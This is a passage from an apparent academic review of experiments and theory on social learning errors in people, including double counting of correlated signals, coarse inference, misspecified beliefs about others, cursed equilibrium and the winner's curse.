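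People in positions 10 to 20 did slightly better in dense networks, as naive inference implies, so accuracy over all 40 positions hardly differed with density. This advantage reversed later than the theory predicts, because participants went against their own signals only 37% as often as fully naive people would. They shared the reluctance to follow others that Weizsäcker found in 2010, but they also double counted the others' signals.

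People in dense networks might also have done worse because they had too many guesses to think about. In a follow-up with 624 people that tested this, the first 32 people in each sequence saw nobody else's guesses, so their own were independent. Later people saw, on average, either a quarter or three quarters of these guesses. Accuracy was 68.2% with few links and 72.5% with many. So people can use many guesses, and extra ones reduce accuracy only when they draw on the same information.

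### Overlap made by computers

Participants in these sequences may have misjudged how other people think, as naive inference assumes, or they may have trouble with overlapping information of any kind. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested the second possibility by having computers create the overlap. Subjects estimated an unknown number, such as how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased signal. One group saw all four signals, while the other saw signal A and its average with each of the other three. Subjects knew how the messages were produced and could recover the hidden signals. For example, they could find B by doubling the average of A and B and subtracting A.

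In one task from a version of the experiment described in Enke and Zimmermann's appendix, the signals were as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 810 | −822 | −99 | 409 | 74.5 |
| Messages with overlap | 810 | −6 | 355.5 | 609.5 | 442.25 |

Averaging the overlapping messages gives signal A a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median estimate was 75 among subjects who saw the separate signals and 208.5 among those who saw the overlapping messages. Both groups had the same information, but the typical subject in the second group corrected for only part of the overlap.

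Enke and Zimmermann scored each subject from 0 (counting every signal once) to 1 (ignoring the overlap completely). In the main experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate ones. Tripling the stakes barely changed the results, and subjects did not improve over the ten tasks. In a statistical model with two types of subjects, 17% were close to 0 and the rest were at about 0.8.

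Subjects in this experiment did not have to guess how other people reasoned, so mistaken beliefs about others' reasoning cannot be the only source of double counting. This agrees with what March and Ziegelmeyer found when computers copied one another. The mistake here is closer to persuasion bias, because subjects overlooked repetition that the experimenter had told them about.

Difficulty matters a great deal, however. In a version with a simpler set of messages, the median fell to 0, although individual answers still varied widely. People can correct for overlap when they notice it and the correction is easy. In a network of 40 people, or even when four people move at once, they are unlikely to notice the overlap or find it easy to correct.

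### Guesses in villages, conversations on campus

Two experiments outside the usual laboratory setting reached opposite results about double counting. They differed in what people could tell one another.

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran the same game with 665 villagers near Bangalore in 2011 and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City, in 2017. In each game, seven people sat apart, each with a map of who could see whom. Each received one signal about which of two bags the experimenters had chosen, and the signal was right five times in seven. They then guessed in rounds, about six on average. Before each new guess they saw what their neighbors had guessed, which was the only information they could share.

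When people can only say A or B, DeGroot's rule amounts to a vote. A person adopts the majority view among her own and her neighbors' last guesses, and keeps her own guess if there is a tie. This can trap a small group in a wrong answer. Take three friends who all see one another, each of whom also sees two outsiders. If all three come to favor the wrong bag, each counts three votes for it and at most two against, so none of them ever changes her mind. The friends form what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a group whose members each have at least as many links inside it as outside. They count one another's guesses again each round, even though an unchanged guess carries no new evidence.

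A Bayesian would behave differently in several ways that the experiment could check. Suppose Amy sees Ben and everyone he sees. If everyone is known to be Bayesian, Ben should copy Amy's last guess, because she knew at least as much as he did. Amy should ignore Ben's guesses after his first, since she has already seen whatever could have changed his mind. The second prediction is the more demanding test because it holds for a Bayesian Amy even if Ben follows the majority rule. Similarly, a Bayesian who has worked out which signal most of the seven people received should never change her guess again.

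In the table, every figure would be 0% if all players were Bayesian and knew it.

| Behavior | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Clans that stayed with a wrong guess when Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| People who failed to copy a neighbor who saw everything they saw | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| People who responded to a neighbor with nothing new to tell them | 93.1% | 61.4% |
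| People who could have known the majority of signals but changed their guess as averaging implies | 94.5% | 60.0% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian, and that the rest followed the majority rule. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, and the Bayesian share of villagers could well be zero. They also considered only these two types, so their results show which of the two describes behavior better but don't rule out other simple rules. Still, the traps could matter in practice. When they simulated the majority rule on maps of real social ties in 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time, between a fifth and a quarter of people on average ended up stuck with the wrong answer.

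In the other experiment, people could say whatever they liked. *Treasure Hunt* (Mobius, Phan and Szeidl, 2015) invited students at a private American university to answer three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. In May 2006, 789 students took part. Each received a suggested answer to every question, which was right 57.5% of the time. They had four days to talk to one another and change their answers, and they reported whom they had talked to. Students who got all three answers right won movie tickets.

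The suggestions were right 55% of the time and the final answers 61%. Among students with at least one recorded conversation, the figures were 57% and 67%. A suggestion given to someone a student had talked to had 40% as much weight in her answer as her own suggestion, and one given to that person's other contacts had 11%. Suggestions given to students further away in the network had no detectable effect.

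Mobius and colleagues tested for double counting by asking whether a suggestion influenced a student more when it could reach her by more paths. Extra paths did not increase the influence of suggestions from people she had talked to directly, but they did for suggestions from people two steps away. This increase could reflect double counting, but extra paths also make a suggestion more likely to reach her at all. If each go-between passes a suggestion on half the time, it has a 50% chance of arriving when there is one path and a 75% chance of arriving at least once when there are two. Adding the second path would therefore raise the suggestion's average influence by half if she ignored repeats, and double it if she counted them.

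Mobius and colleagues fitted a model that allows for lost messages and includes a parameter for double counting, where 0 means none and 1 means that people count every repeat. They estimated a value close to 0 and could reject full double counting. They explain this by suggesting that students tagged information by saying where it came from. If Ben and Cara both tell Dana that Amy suggested Napoleon, Dana knows she has heard about only one suggestion. If she saw only that Ben and Cara had both chosen Napoleon, she would have to work out how much of their agreement came from Amy.

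Nobody recorded what the students on campus said, so the idea that they tagged information with its source is an inference from the pattern of their answers. The two experiments also differed in more than the form of communication. The campus students and the villagers differed in education, but the Mexican students were highly educated too, and they still responded to uninformative neighbors 61% of the time when they could see only guesses. The difference in how much information was repeated is harder to rule out as an explanation. Suggestions traveled at most two steps on campus, so few repeats reached anyone, whereas players in the seven-person games saw all their neighbors' guesses in every round. Mobius and colleagues suspect that double counting is worst for the topics people discuss most, because information then arrives from many directions and its sources become hard to track.

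Hearing other people's reasons instead of seeing their choices should help most when each reason comes separately and with its source named. A person who hears the same named source twice then only has to ignore the repeat. Enke and Zimmermann's subjects knew exactly where the overlap came from, but each message combined two signals, so they had to separate them by arithmetic, and most did not fully manage it. Naming sources helps less with the opposite mistake, which is giving too little weight to other people's information. The students still gave a direct contact's suggestion less than half the weight of their own. This may be partly because some conversations never got as far as the answer, but Conlon and colleagues found a similar discount even when people watched their partner draw the evidence.

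## How far the results depend on the exact mistake: theory from 2013 to 2026

Eyster and Rabin showed in 2014 that even slight redundancy neglect can leave a crowd certain that the worse restaurant is better. Other mistakes do no lasting harm if they are small, and one helps. The outcome depends largely on how fast an error grows as more people choose and on whether new evidence keeps coming in.

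### People who know only averages

In *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2005), Philippe Jehiel described people who sort situations into groups, called analogy classes, and learn only how others behave on average in each class. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, gives a general definition. Let P(c) be how often situation c arises, and σ(a | c) the probability that the person who has to act in it takes action a. A player expects action a, in every situation in a class, with probability

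β(a) = Σ P(c) × σ(a | c) / Σ P(c), summed over the situations in the class

In equilibrium, everyone makes the choice that is best given such expectations, and those choices produce the averages that people expect.

Common situations dominate the average. Suppose 80% of used cars are lemons, whose owners all sell, and the rest are peaches, whose owners all keep them. If a buyer puts both kinds of owner in one class, she expects 80% of peach owners to sell, as a fully cursed buyer would. She makes no mistake if she puts them in separate classes.

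The predictions therefore depend on the classes. Jehiel suggests that the classes may reflect the statistics people happen to receive, the features they notice most, or a simplification that helps them learn. Jehiel and Weber (2025), in *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium*, instead assume that players sort games into a fixed number of classes to predict their opponents as accurately as possible. In some environments, more than one way of sorting can sustain itself, so people in the same environment may hold different beliefs. In others, no single way is stable, and players have to mix several.

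Guarino and Jehiel (2013), in *Social Learning with Coarse Inference*, applied the idea to people who choose in sequence. In their model, people know only how often others make each statement in each state, which is the coarse inference that Angrisani and colleagues tested.

The first three diners say exactly what naive diners would. In log odds, their statements are λ₁, λ₁ + λ₂ and 2λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃. The difference appears with the fourth. A naive diner takes the third statement at face value. A coarse diner knows how much more common that statement is when A is better than when B is. If all the sets of signals that lead to the same statement are equally strong evidence, this tells her what evidence the third diner really had, which is λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃. The fourth diner therefore states

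naive: λ₁ + (λ₁ + λ₂) + (2λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) + λ₄ = 4λ₁ + 2λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄

coarse: λ₁ + (λ₁ + λ₂) + (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) + λ₄ = 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄

The coarse diner still counts early signals too often, because she adds up statements that overlap. But each new statement adds only one more copy of the first signal, instead of doubling its weight. Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, gives this difference as the reason coarse diners learn the truth. After t statements, the first signal has a weight of t, out of a total of t(t+1)/2 for all t signals. The first signal's share is therefore 2/(t+1), which shrinks to zero, whereas for naive diners it never falls below one half.

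The table returns to the example in which the first signal has log odds of −2 and all later ones have +0.5.

| Diner | Rational log odds on A | Coarse log odds on A | Naive log odds on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −4 | −6 |
| 6 | +0.5 | −4.5 | −24 |
| 10 | +2.5 | +0.5 | −384 |
| 15 | +5 | +18 | −12,288 |

Coarse diners recover from the bad start four places later in the queue than rational diners do, and then become far too sure of the right answer. By the measure Dasaratha and He used for networks, a long queue of coarse diners is as reliable as one of rational diners who ignore a quarter of the signals.

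This recovery requires people to state their exact beliefs. Guarino and Jehiel found that when people instead choose from a limited set of options, coarse inference causes lasting inefficiency even if some signals are arbitrarily strong.

### Misjudging how many people copy

Bohren's model has two options, A and B. A share p of diners see the earlier choices, while the others rely only on their own signals. Diners who see the earlier choices can't tell who else saw them, and they believe the share is p̂. Naive inference corresponds to the extreme case in which everyone sees the earlier choices but thinks nobody else does.

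Suppose that signals are right two times in three, half of the diners watch the queue, and A is better, but the watchers have all become convinced of B. On average, two of every three diners then go to B: all the watchers and a third of the others. The remaining one goes to A. She must have relied on her own signal, so her choice counts as one full signal for A. A choice of B may be a copy, so in base-2 log odds it counts as only

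log₂[(2 + p̂) / (1 + 2p̂)]

If the watchers know that half of the diners watch, each choice of B counts as 0.32. Two choices of B then add 0.64 to the case for B and one choice of A takes away 1, so the watchers gradually lose confidence in B. If they think that only 20% watch, each choice of B counts as 0.65. Two choices of B then add 1.30, which outweighs the choice of A, and the crowd can stay wrong forever.

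The opposite mistake is harmful too. If watchers think that 80% of diners watch, they count a choice that agrees with the crowd as only 0.11 and a choice against it as 1. Even when the crowd is right to favor A, one of every six diners goes to B. The five who go to A add 0.53 and the one who goes to B takes away 1, so the watchers lose confidence in the truth and keep switching between the restaurants forever.

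Bohren proves that two thresholds exist, one below the true share and one above it. The table lists them for signals that are correct two-thirds of the time.

| True share of watchers | A wrong crowd may last forever if watchers put the share | Watchers are sure to learn the truth if they put it | Watchers never settle if they put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | (cannot happen) | Below 49% | Above 49% |
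| 50% | Below 32% | Between 32% and 66% | Above 66% |
| 80% | Below 72% | Between 72% and 86% | Above 86% |
| 90% | Below 86% | Between 86% and 93% | Above 93% |

Small errors are harmless here, unlike in Eyster and Rabin's 2014 model, because some diners always act on their own signals. Their choices keep adding new evidence, which a small mistake cannot outweigh. Smaller errors become harmful as more people watch the queue and fewer act on their own signals.

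The direction of the mistake affects when public information is most useful. Bohren gives the example of parents who wonder whether vaccines cause autism and see other parents refuse to vaccinate. If they treat too many of these refusals as independent, a health agency has to respond early, before the false belief becomes entrenched. Once parents have settled on the right choice, they are likely to stick with it without further information. If they treat too few choices as independent, the agency has to keep informing them indefinitely, because even a correct consensus will otherwise break down.

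Bohren cites a 2010 experiment by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues as evidence that people err in the first direction. Participants with better signals than the others should have broken every cascade that contradicted their signals. They broke 65% of these cascades after two identical choices, but only 15% after five or more.

### A test for many kinds of mistake

Bohren and Hauser (2017), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, a paper they completed in 2021, turned this reasoning into a general test. Suppose that everyone has become certain of one answer. The test compares the choices people then make with the choices they would expect to see if that answer were right and if it were wrong. It measures the gap between an actual share q and an expected share r by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

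KL(q, r) = q log(q/r) + (1−q) log[(1−q)/(1−r)]

The belief can last if the actual choices are closer to what people expect when the belief is right than to what they expect when it is wrong. In Bohren's example, where half of the diners watch the queue and A is better, the test gives these results.

| Watchers are certain of | Share they think watch | Actual share who go there | Expected share if they are right | Expected share if they are wrong | Can the belief last? |
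|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 67% | 73% | 47% | Yes |
| B | 50% | 67% | 83% | 67% | No |
| A | 50% | 83% | 83% | 67% | Yes |
| A | 80% | 83% | 93% | 87% | No |

In the last row the watchers are right, but they expect so many people to copy that 83% looks like weak support.

The same test applies to people who overreact to signals or slant them towards the answer they prefer, and to populations in which different people make different mistakes. People who make different mistakes may see the same choices and become permanently certain of opposite answers. Someone with no bias can do as badly as the biased people around her if she doesn't know about their bias. In one of Bohren and Hauser's applications, people who overreact to signals learn the truth from signals alone, but their beliefs may cycle forever if they learn from one another.

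Bohren and Hauser also prove that people learn the truth with probability one if their picture of the world is close enough to correct. This holds when there are two possible states and each state makes some choice more common, whatever people currently believe. In the restaurant example, the diners who ignore the queue guarantee the second condition. Their framework does not cover coarse inference, because a coarse diner's picture of others depends on how people behave in equilibrium.

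### Small mistakes about other people's tastes

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, found a setting in which tiny errors ruin learning. People are trying to learn an unknown quality that can take any value within a range. Each person gets one private signal about it at the start. In every later period she makes a choice and sees the choice of one randomly selected person, but she never finds out how good her own choices were. People have different tastes, and everyone is slightly wrong about how tastes vary in the population.

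If people were right about tastes, they would all learn the true quality. But Frick and colleagues prove that for any given quality, some arbitrarily small misperception of tastes makes everyone certain of that quality, whatever the truth is.

The proof builds on a simplified model in which everyone sees what share of the population made each choice. Suppose that a restaurant's quality lies between 0 and 100. When people believe that it is x, the share who go there is

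actual share = 20% + 0.60x%

but everyone thinks that it is

expected share = 19% + 0.62x%

The expected and actual shares never differ by more than one percentage point. If a restaurant's true quality is 90 and people begin by believing this, 74% of them go. They expected 74.8%, so they lower their estimate to 88.7. Slightly fewer people then go, again fewer than expected, so they lower the estimate further. Each round moves the estimate about 3% of the way to 50, the only value at which the expected and actual shares agree. The estimate for a restaurant with a true quality of 10 also ends up at 50.

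People are learning from choices that increasingly reflect only one another's beliefs. Frick and colleagues call such learning decoupled from the truth. But they note in their 2019 draft that a person who makes this mistake will be only slightly wrong if no one else does. In the example, she would settle on 88.7, because everyone else's choices would still reflect the true quality.

The error in the example amounts to underestimating how much tastes differ, and it pulls beliefs towards the middle. Underestimating the number of fake recommendations pushes beliefs upwards instead. Suppose that, at every level of quality, people expect the share of visitors to be one percentage point lower than it will be. They read the extra visitors as a sign of quality and raise their estimate by 1.7 points each round, until even the worst restaurant seems perfect.

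Misperception is less likely to prevent learning when there are fewer possible answers. If quality could only be a multiple of ten, the estimate in the first example would stay at 90, since 74% is much closer to the 74.8% expected at 90 than to the 68.6% expected at 80. If quality could be any whole number, the estimate would fall and settle at 65. Frick and colleagues prove that people can still learn the true state despite some misperception whenever the number of possible states is finite, but that the amount they can tolerate shrinks to zero as the states become more finely divided. They suggest that a consumer protection agency might do better to publish vague rather than precise information.

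Only fairly specific misperceptions lead society to the same belief whatever the truth is. More typically, society settles on one of a few beliefs, each of which can result from a range of true qualities. Frick and colleagues also show that queues in which each newcomer has a new signal can be fragile, unless something keeps choices informative when the public belief is strong. Whether small errors matter therefore depends on the setting as much as on the error.

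### Truths that a naive society abandons

Naive inference is a large error, but in the 2010 model it does harm only when the early signals happen to be misleading. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin show that with other possible states or tastes, the error can do harm even when the early signals are not misleading, as with the two investment projects, where a later group unlearned what an earlier one knew.

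In another of their examples, farmers decide whether to plant a new seed that suits either salty or less salty soil. Farmers with the right soil gain from planting it, and the others lose the same amount. Everyone knows that 70% of farmers have salty soil. Half of the farmers have a private signal about which soil the seed suits, and it is right 80% of the time. The rest have no signal and keep the old seed. The farmers live in a row of large villages, and each village sees only what the previous one planted.

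Suppose that the seed suits the less salty soil. In the first village, the farmers who plant it are those whose signal matches their own soil:

½ × (30% × 80% + 70% × 20%) = 19%

If the seed suited salty soil, the share would be 31%. The second village sees 19% and correctly infers that the seed suits less salty soil. The 30% of farmers with less salty soil all plant it.

The third village is naive, so it thinks the second village's farmers relied only on their private signals. It expects either 19% or 31% of them to have planted the seed. It sees 30%, so it concludes that the seed suits salty soil. The 70% with salty soil then plant it and the other 30% don't, so every farmer makes the wrong choice. The fourth village sees 70%, which is more than it expected in either case but closer to 31%, so it makes the same mistake, as does every village after it.

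Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin call a state abandoned if a naive society can never settle on it, even when it is true. To find these states, they compare the choices people make when certain of a state with the choices they would make in each possible state using only their private signals. If a different state gives the closest match, the next generation moves away from the truth. In the example, this stops when more than about 61% of farmers have private signals, because the first village's choices then look more like those of people who know the answer.

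If everyone has the same tastes and there are more possible states than options, some states are always abandoned. This result doesn't depend on large groups, although they make it easy for the second generation to learn the truth. When people choose one at a time and see all earlier choices, they still never become certain of an abandoned state.

A long list of options can make matters worse. Suppose that many unproven treatments exist for an illness and none of them works well. Most patients would rather go without, but a desperate minority will try anything. After the first generation, these patients know which treatment is least bad and all choose it. Naive observers think that so many independent decisions would be unlikely to coincide unless the treatment were effective. Eventually all patients take it, including the majority who would be better off without it.

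### When underrating others helps

Moderately cursed diners can help those who choose after them, because they follow the crowd less readily. *The hazards and benefits of condescension in social learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a low opinion of other people's information can have the same effect.

Arieli and colleagues use Brandl and colleagues' exponent α, which is higher when strong signals are rarer. Rational people make a finite expected number of wrong choices only if α is below 1. Arieli and colleagues assume that people read their own signals correctly but think the exponent for everyone else's signals is α̃. They call people condescending if α̃ is above α.

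Consider a run of n people who all choose A. The public belief in B has by then fallen to roughly n^(−1/α̃), and the next person breaks the run only if her own signal is strong enough to overcome that. The chance of this is roughly

n^(−α/α̃) if the crowd is wrong

n^(−(α+1)/α̃) if the crowd is right

The second chance is smaller because strong signals are rarely misleading. A run can last forever only if the sum of these chances over all n is finite, which requires the exponent on n to be below −1. The table shows what this condition implies for signals with α = 1, such as those in Eyster and Rabin's simulation.

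| α̃ | Chance that the next person breaks a wrong run | Chance that she breaks a correct run | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | n^(−2) | n^(−4) | Wrong crowds may last forever |
| 1 (correct) | n^(−1) | n^(−2) | People learn the truth, but the expected number of wrong choices is infinite |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−1.33) | The expected number of wrong choices is finite |
| 2.5 | n^(−0.4) | n^(−0.8) | No crowd lasts, and people keep switching |

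In general, mistaken people make a finite expected number of wrong choices exactly when α̃ is above α by less than 1. Mild condescension therefore keeps the expected number of wrong choices finite, which Brandl and colleagues' planner could not do for these signals with any finite bonus budget. As with cursedness, the mistake harms the person who makes it but helps the people who choose after her.

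This may make the reluctance to follow others that Weizsäcker measured look better, but the theorem concerns endless queues and beliefs about extremely strong, rare signals. Experiments in which every signal has the same known reliability therefore cannot show whether people's condescension is the useful kind.

### Whether correct beliefs win out

People might also correct their mistakes by paying to learn how to read the queue, as in the model by Fedyaeva and colleagues. A diner pays if the lesson would improve her choice by more than it costs. The lesson may also sharpen her own signal. Suppose it raises her signal's accuracy from two in three to six in seven, and two people have already gone to A. Without the lesson, she follows them and is right 80% of the time. With it, she follows her own signal and is right 86% of the time, so she would pay up to about 6% of what a correct choice is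 worth. A small subsidy leads more people to take the lesson, which breaks wrong cascades sooner.

Education is guaranteed to end a wrong cascade only if it stays valuable, which is a demanding condition. If the first educated diner in this example also chooses A, the odds on A rise to 24 to 1. No later diner's signal can then reverse them, so nobody has a reason to pay for the lesson. The model also assumes that people judge the lesson's value by reading the queue correctly, even though they misread it. A naive diner who has seen ten choices of A is almost certain that A is better and would see little point in paying for a lesson.

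Mistakes could also disappear because people who make them do worse. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (2020, revised 2025), He and Libgober study two groups with different beliefs about how the world works, whose members meet in pairs to play a game. The group that earns more grows. The group with correct beliefs does not always earn more, because a mistaken player may stick to an action that a rational opponent then has to adapt to. A mistake may also die out when it is rare but spread when it is common, because what people infer depends on whom they meet.

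Analogy-based reasoning can survive in this way. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing either to stop and take the larger share of a growing sum or to pass. If both reason correctly backward from the last turn, the first player stops at once. Players who know only how often others pass on average may keep passing, which lets the sum grow. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober find that such players can enter a population of correct reasoners and coexist with them in stable proportions.

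There is no such advantage in the restaurant queue, because nobody's meal depends on how other people react to her choice. A diner with correct beliefs does at least as well on average as a mistaken one at the same point in the queue. Arieli and colleagues suggest that mild condescension might still persist, because condescending people learn the truth faster as a group. This would require competition between whole groups, since within any one group the person who judges others correctly still does better.

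## Observed and hypothetical choices: what kind of error cursedness is, 2009 to 2026

Cursed equilibrium fits much of the evidence on the winner's curse, but Eyster and Rabin left open what goes wrong in a cursed bidder's reasoning. She may wrongly believe that her rivals' bids have little to do with their estimates. Or she may understand her rivals well enough but never ask what she would learn by winning. A bidder has to imagine winning, whereas a diner in the restaurant queue sees where the people ahead of her went. If cursedness is a failure to think through events that haven't happened, it should largely disappear in the queue.

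### A takeover game with no seller

Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested the first explanation by removing the other player. Participants saw 100 face-down cards on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. They bid and then turned over a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise they neither paid nor received anything. The payoffs match those of the takeover game, so the best bid is zero, but there is no seller whose behavior participants could misjudge.

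People still bid too much. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across versions of the sessions, close to the 37.5 that a fully cursed buyer would offer a real seller. To check that people weren't overbidding just because bidding zero was boring, Charness and Levin also used cards worth 20 to 119, for which the best bid is 40, which makes a profit. More than 80% of these bids were too high. They averaged 63 with brief instructions and 68 with detailed ones, while a fully cursed buyer would bid 62.5.

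In a simpler version, half of the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. Suppose a fully cursed bidder treats the computer as a seller. She thinks any card she wins is worth 74.25 to her on average, so she won't bid 99. She bids zero, as a rational person would, because that bid wins half the time and costs nothing. But only 30% to 59% of bids were zero, and most of the others were 99 or 100. A bid of 99 is equally likely to gain 49.5 or lose 99, so it loses 24.75 on average. Participants understood that bids between 0 and 99 made no sense, but many did not go on to compare a bid of 0 with a bid of 99.

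Charness and Levin then offered 46 other people the same gambles as a plain choice between lotteries, and 39 of them chose the one equivalent to bidding zero. A taste for gambling therefore explains few of the high bids. People choosing between the lotteries were told what would happen if the card was low or high, while bidders had to work it out. Charness and Levin concluded that people struggle with contingent reasoning, or working out what would follow from an event that may or may not occur. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) reviews the many experiments that have since documented such failures.

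Eyster and Rabin anticipated part of this result in 2005, when they suggested that cursed players may never look for a relationship between others' actions and their information, rather than believing there is none. Someone could overlook the relationship between winning a card and its value in the same way. This looser reading can explain the results with 100 cards, but not the bids of 99 in the simpler version.

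### The level-k rival

*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) had explained the winner's curse by a different false belief. Its level-1 bidder thinks that her rivals bid at random, so she infers nothing about their estimates from winning. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, she bids exactly as a fully cursed bidder does. The level-k model can also explain some overbidding in auctions where each bidder knows what the object is worth to her, which cursedness cannot explain because such a bidder has nothing to learn from winning.

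The two theories differ more at level 2. In Avery and Kagel's auctions, the object is worth x + y, the sum of the two bidders' numbers, and a level-1 bidder with number y bids y + 2.5. A level-2 bidder with number x who wins against her therefore gains

(x + y) − (y + 2.5) = x − 2.5

Whatever y is, the level-2 bidder wants to win against every level-1 rival if x is above 2.5 and lose to all of them if x is below 2.5. A few such bidders among many at level 1 would make average bids rise more steeply with x than under full cursedness. The experienced subjects' bids did rise more steeply, which Eyster and Rabin explained by partial cursedness.

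Crawford and Iriberri meant their model to describe people's first responses to an unfamiliar game, whereas cursed equilibrium assumes that players already know how others tend to act. They quote Drew Fudenberg's observation that cursedness typically declines with experience, which suggests that it is not an equilibrium phenomenon.

The level-k model does worse in the takeover game. A level-1 buyer thinks the seller accepts any offer with the same probability, so she offers nothing. Responding to an early version of the card experiment, Crawford and Iriberri argued that something like level-k thinking might still describe how people respond to problems that are hard in the same way as predicting other people. This would keep the model as a description of behavior, but without the claim that false beliefs about other people cause the curse.

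### Bidding against oneself

The card experiment was not an auction and had no treatment with a human opponent for comparison. *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?* (Ivanov, Levin and Niederle, 2010) addressed both points. In its second-price auction, two bidders each receive a whole number from 0 to 10, and the object is worth the higher number.

A bidder should bid exactly her own number x. The object is worth at least x, so she never gains by bidding less. Suppose she bids more than x and this makes her win at a price above x. If her rival never bids below his own number, the price is also at least his number, so she pays at least what the object is worth.

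A fully cursed bidder ignores this and bids the object's average value given her own number, which is

(x² + x + 110) / 22

This is 5 if her number is 0, about 6.4 if it is 5, and 10 if it is 10. A level-1 bidder does the same.

In the first part of the experiment, 62 people played 11 auctions against one another and received each number once. In the second part, each person played against a computer that used that person's earlier bids. If the computer received a 4, for example, it bid what the participant had bid with a 4. Someone who had overbid with every number now knew that her opponent overbid too, and should have lowered each bid to the number she received.

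In the first part, 25 people overbid in most of their auctions. In the second part, only six of them mostly bid their own numbers or less, while 14 continued to overbid, and their typical bids did not fall. Only 23% of the bids by these 14 people were best responses to their own earlier bids. Showing participants a list of their earlier bids made little difference. In another version, the rules prevented everyone from bidding below their own number, which made overbidding a mistake whatever they believed about the other player. People overbid by as much as before.

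Esponda and Vespa objected that people also overbid in second-price auctions when they know what the object is worth to them, so some of the overbidding may have nothing to do with inference. Many participants also seem to have misunderstood the auction. In the first part, 31% made most of their bids either below their own number or above 10, the highest possible value. Neither cursedness nor level-k thinking explains such bids.

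Cursedness can still explain the overbidding if it is a failure of inference. The fully cursed bid depends only on the bidder's own number, so she has no reason to change it when she learns how her opponent bids. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that cursed equilibrium can still hold if people follow a fixed rule of thumb, if they overlook the link between numbers and bids equally in every version, or if they know how others bid but fail to learn from winning. They note that the last possibility departs from the formal definition, in which players have wrong beliefs but draw the right conclusions from them.

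In *Decomposing the Winner's Curse*, Nagel, Niederle and Vespa (2025) also had people bid against computers that copied each person's own past behavior. According to *Cursed Rationalizability*, this experiment too produced evidence against the view that cursed bidders literally hold false beliefs about their opponents.

### Votes seen and votes imagined

If the difficulty lies in imagining events, people should do better once an event has happened. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, tested this with a voting task that requires almost no arithmetic. The details here come from an earlier version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012).

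A computer draws a ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The participant knows how many are red but does not see the ball. She and two computers vote on its color, and she earns $2 if the majority is right. The computers see the ball and follow a rule that she knows. If the ball is red, both vote Red. If it is blue, each votes Blue with a given probability and Red otherwise.

The voter should always vote Blue. Her vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue. A fully cursed voter misses this and votes for the more common color in the jar. If a share p of the balls are red, a voter with cursedness χ thinks the ball is red with probability χp when the computers disagree, so she votes Red if χp is above one half. With six red balls out of ten, she does so if χ is above 5/6.

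In a second version, participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own. This made a large difference, although the 2005 model implies that it should make none.

| Condition | Share who failed to use the information in the computers' votes |
|---|---|
| Votes hidden, no feedback between rounds | 79% |
| Votes hidden, detailed feedback | 50% |
| Votes visible | 22% |
| Votes hidden, people who had succeeded when votes were visible | 79% |

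The last row is the most informative. These people had shown that they could work out the ball's color from a split vote, but most did not do so when they had to imagine the split. False beliefs about the computers cannot explain this, because participants knew their rule in both versions.

A third version suggests that the mistake is broader than cursedness. The participant now earned $2 if at least one of the three votes was right. The computers did not see the ball. The first voted Red with probability q. The second saw the first's vote and voted Red with certainty if it was Blue and with probability q if it was Red. At least one computer therefore always voted Red, so the participant was sure to win if the ball was red and needed to vote Blue in case it was blue. In the 2005 model, a cursed player neglects only the link between others' actions and their private information. The computers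 had no private information about the ball, so a cursed player would still vote Blue, but 65% of participants did not.

Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, tested whether uncertainty itself adds to the difficulty. In their takeover game, a company is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its seller. They compared this with a version in which the buyer makes the same offer to two companies, one worth 20 and the other 120. An offer of 20 buys only the first company and makes a profit of 10. An offer of 120 buys both for 240, but they are worth only 210 to the buyer. Both versions require the same calculation, but the second involves no uncertainty. People made better offers in the second version, so part of the difficulty comes from having to consider several possible outcomes when only one will occur.

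In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) divide contingent thinking into two tasks: updating on information that hasn't arrived, and comparing several possible pieces of information at once. A Bayesian would reach the same belief whether she thought about a piece of evidence before or after seeing it.

Making events more concrete doesn't always help, however. In *Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse*, giving bidders feedback on a bid before it became final reduced both overbidding and underbidding, but additional information also had some negative effects.

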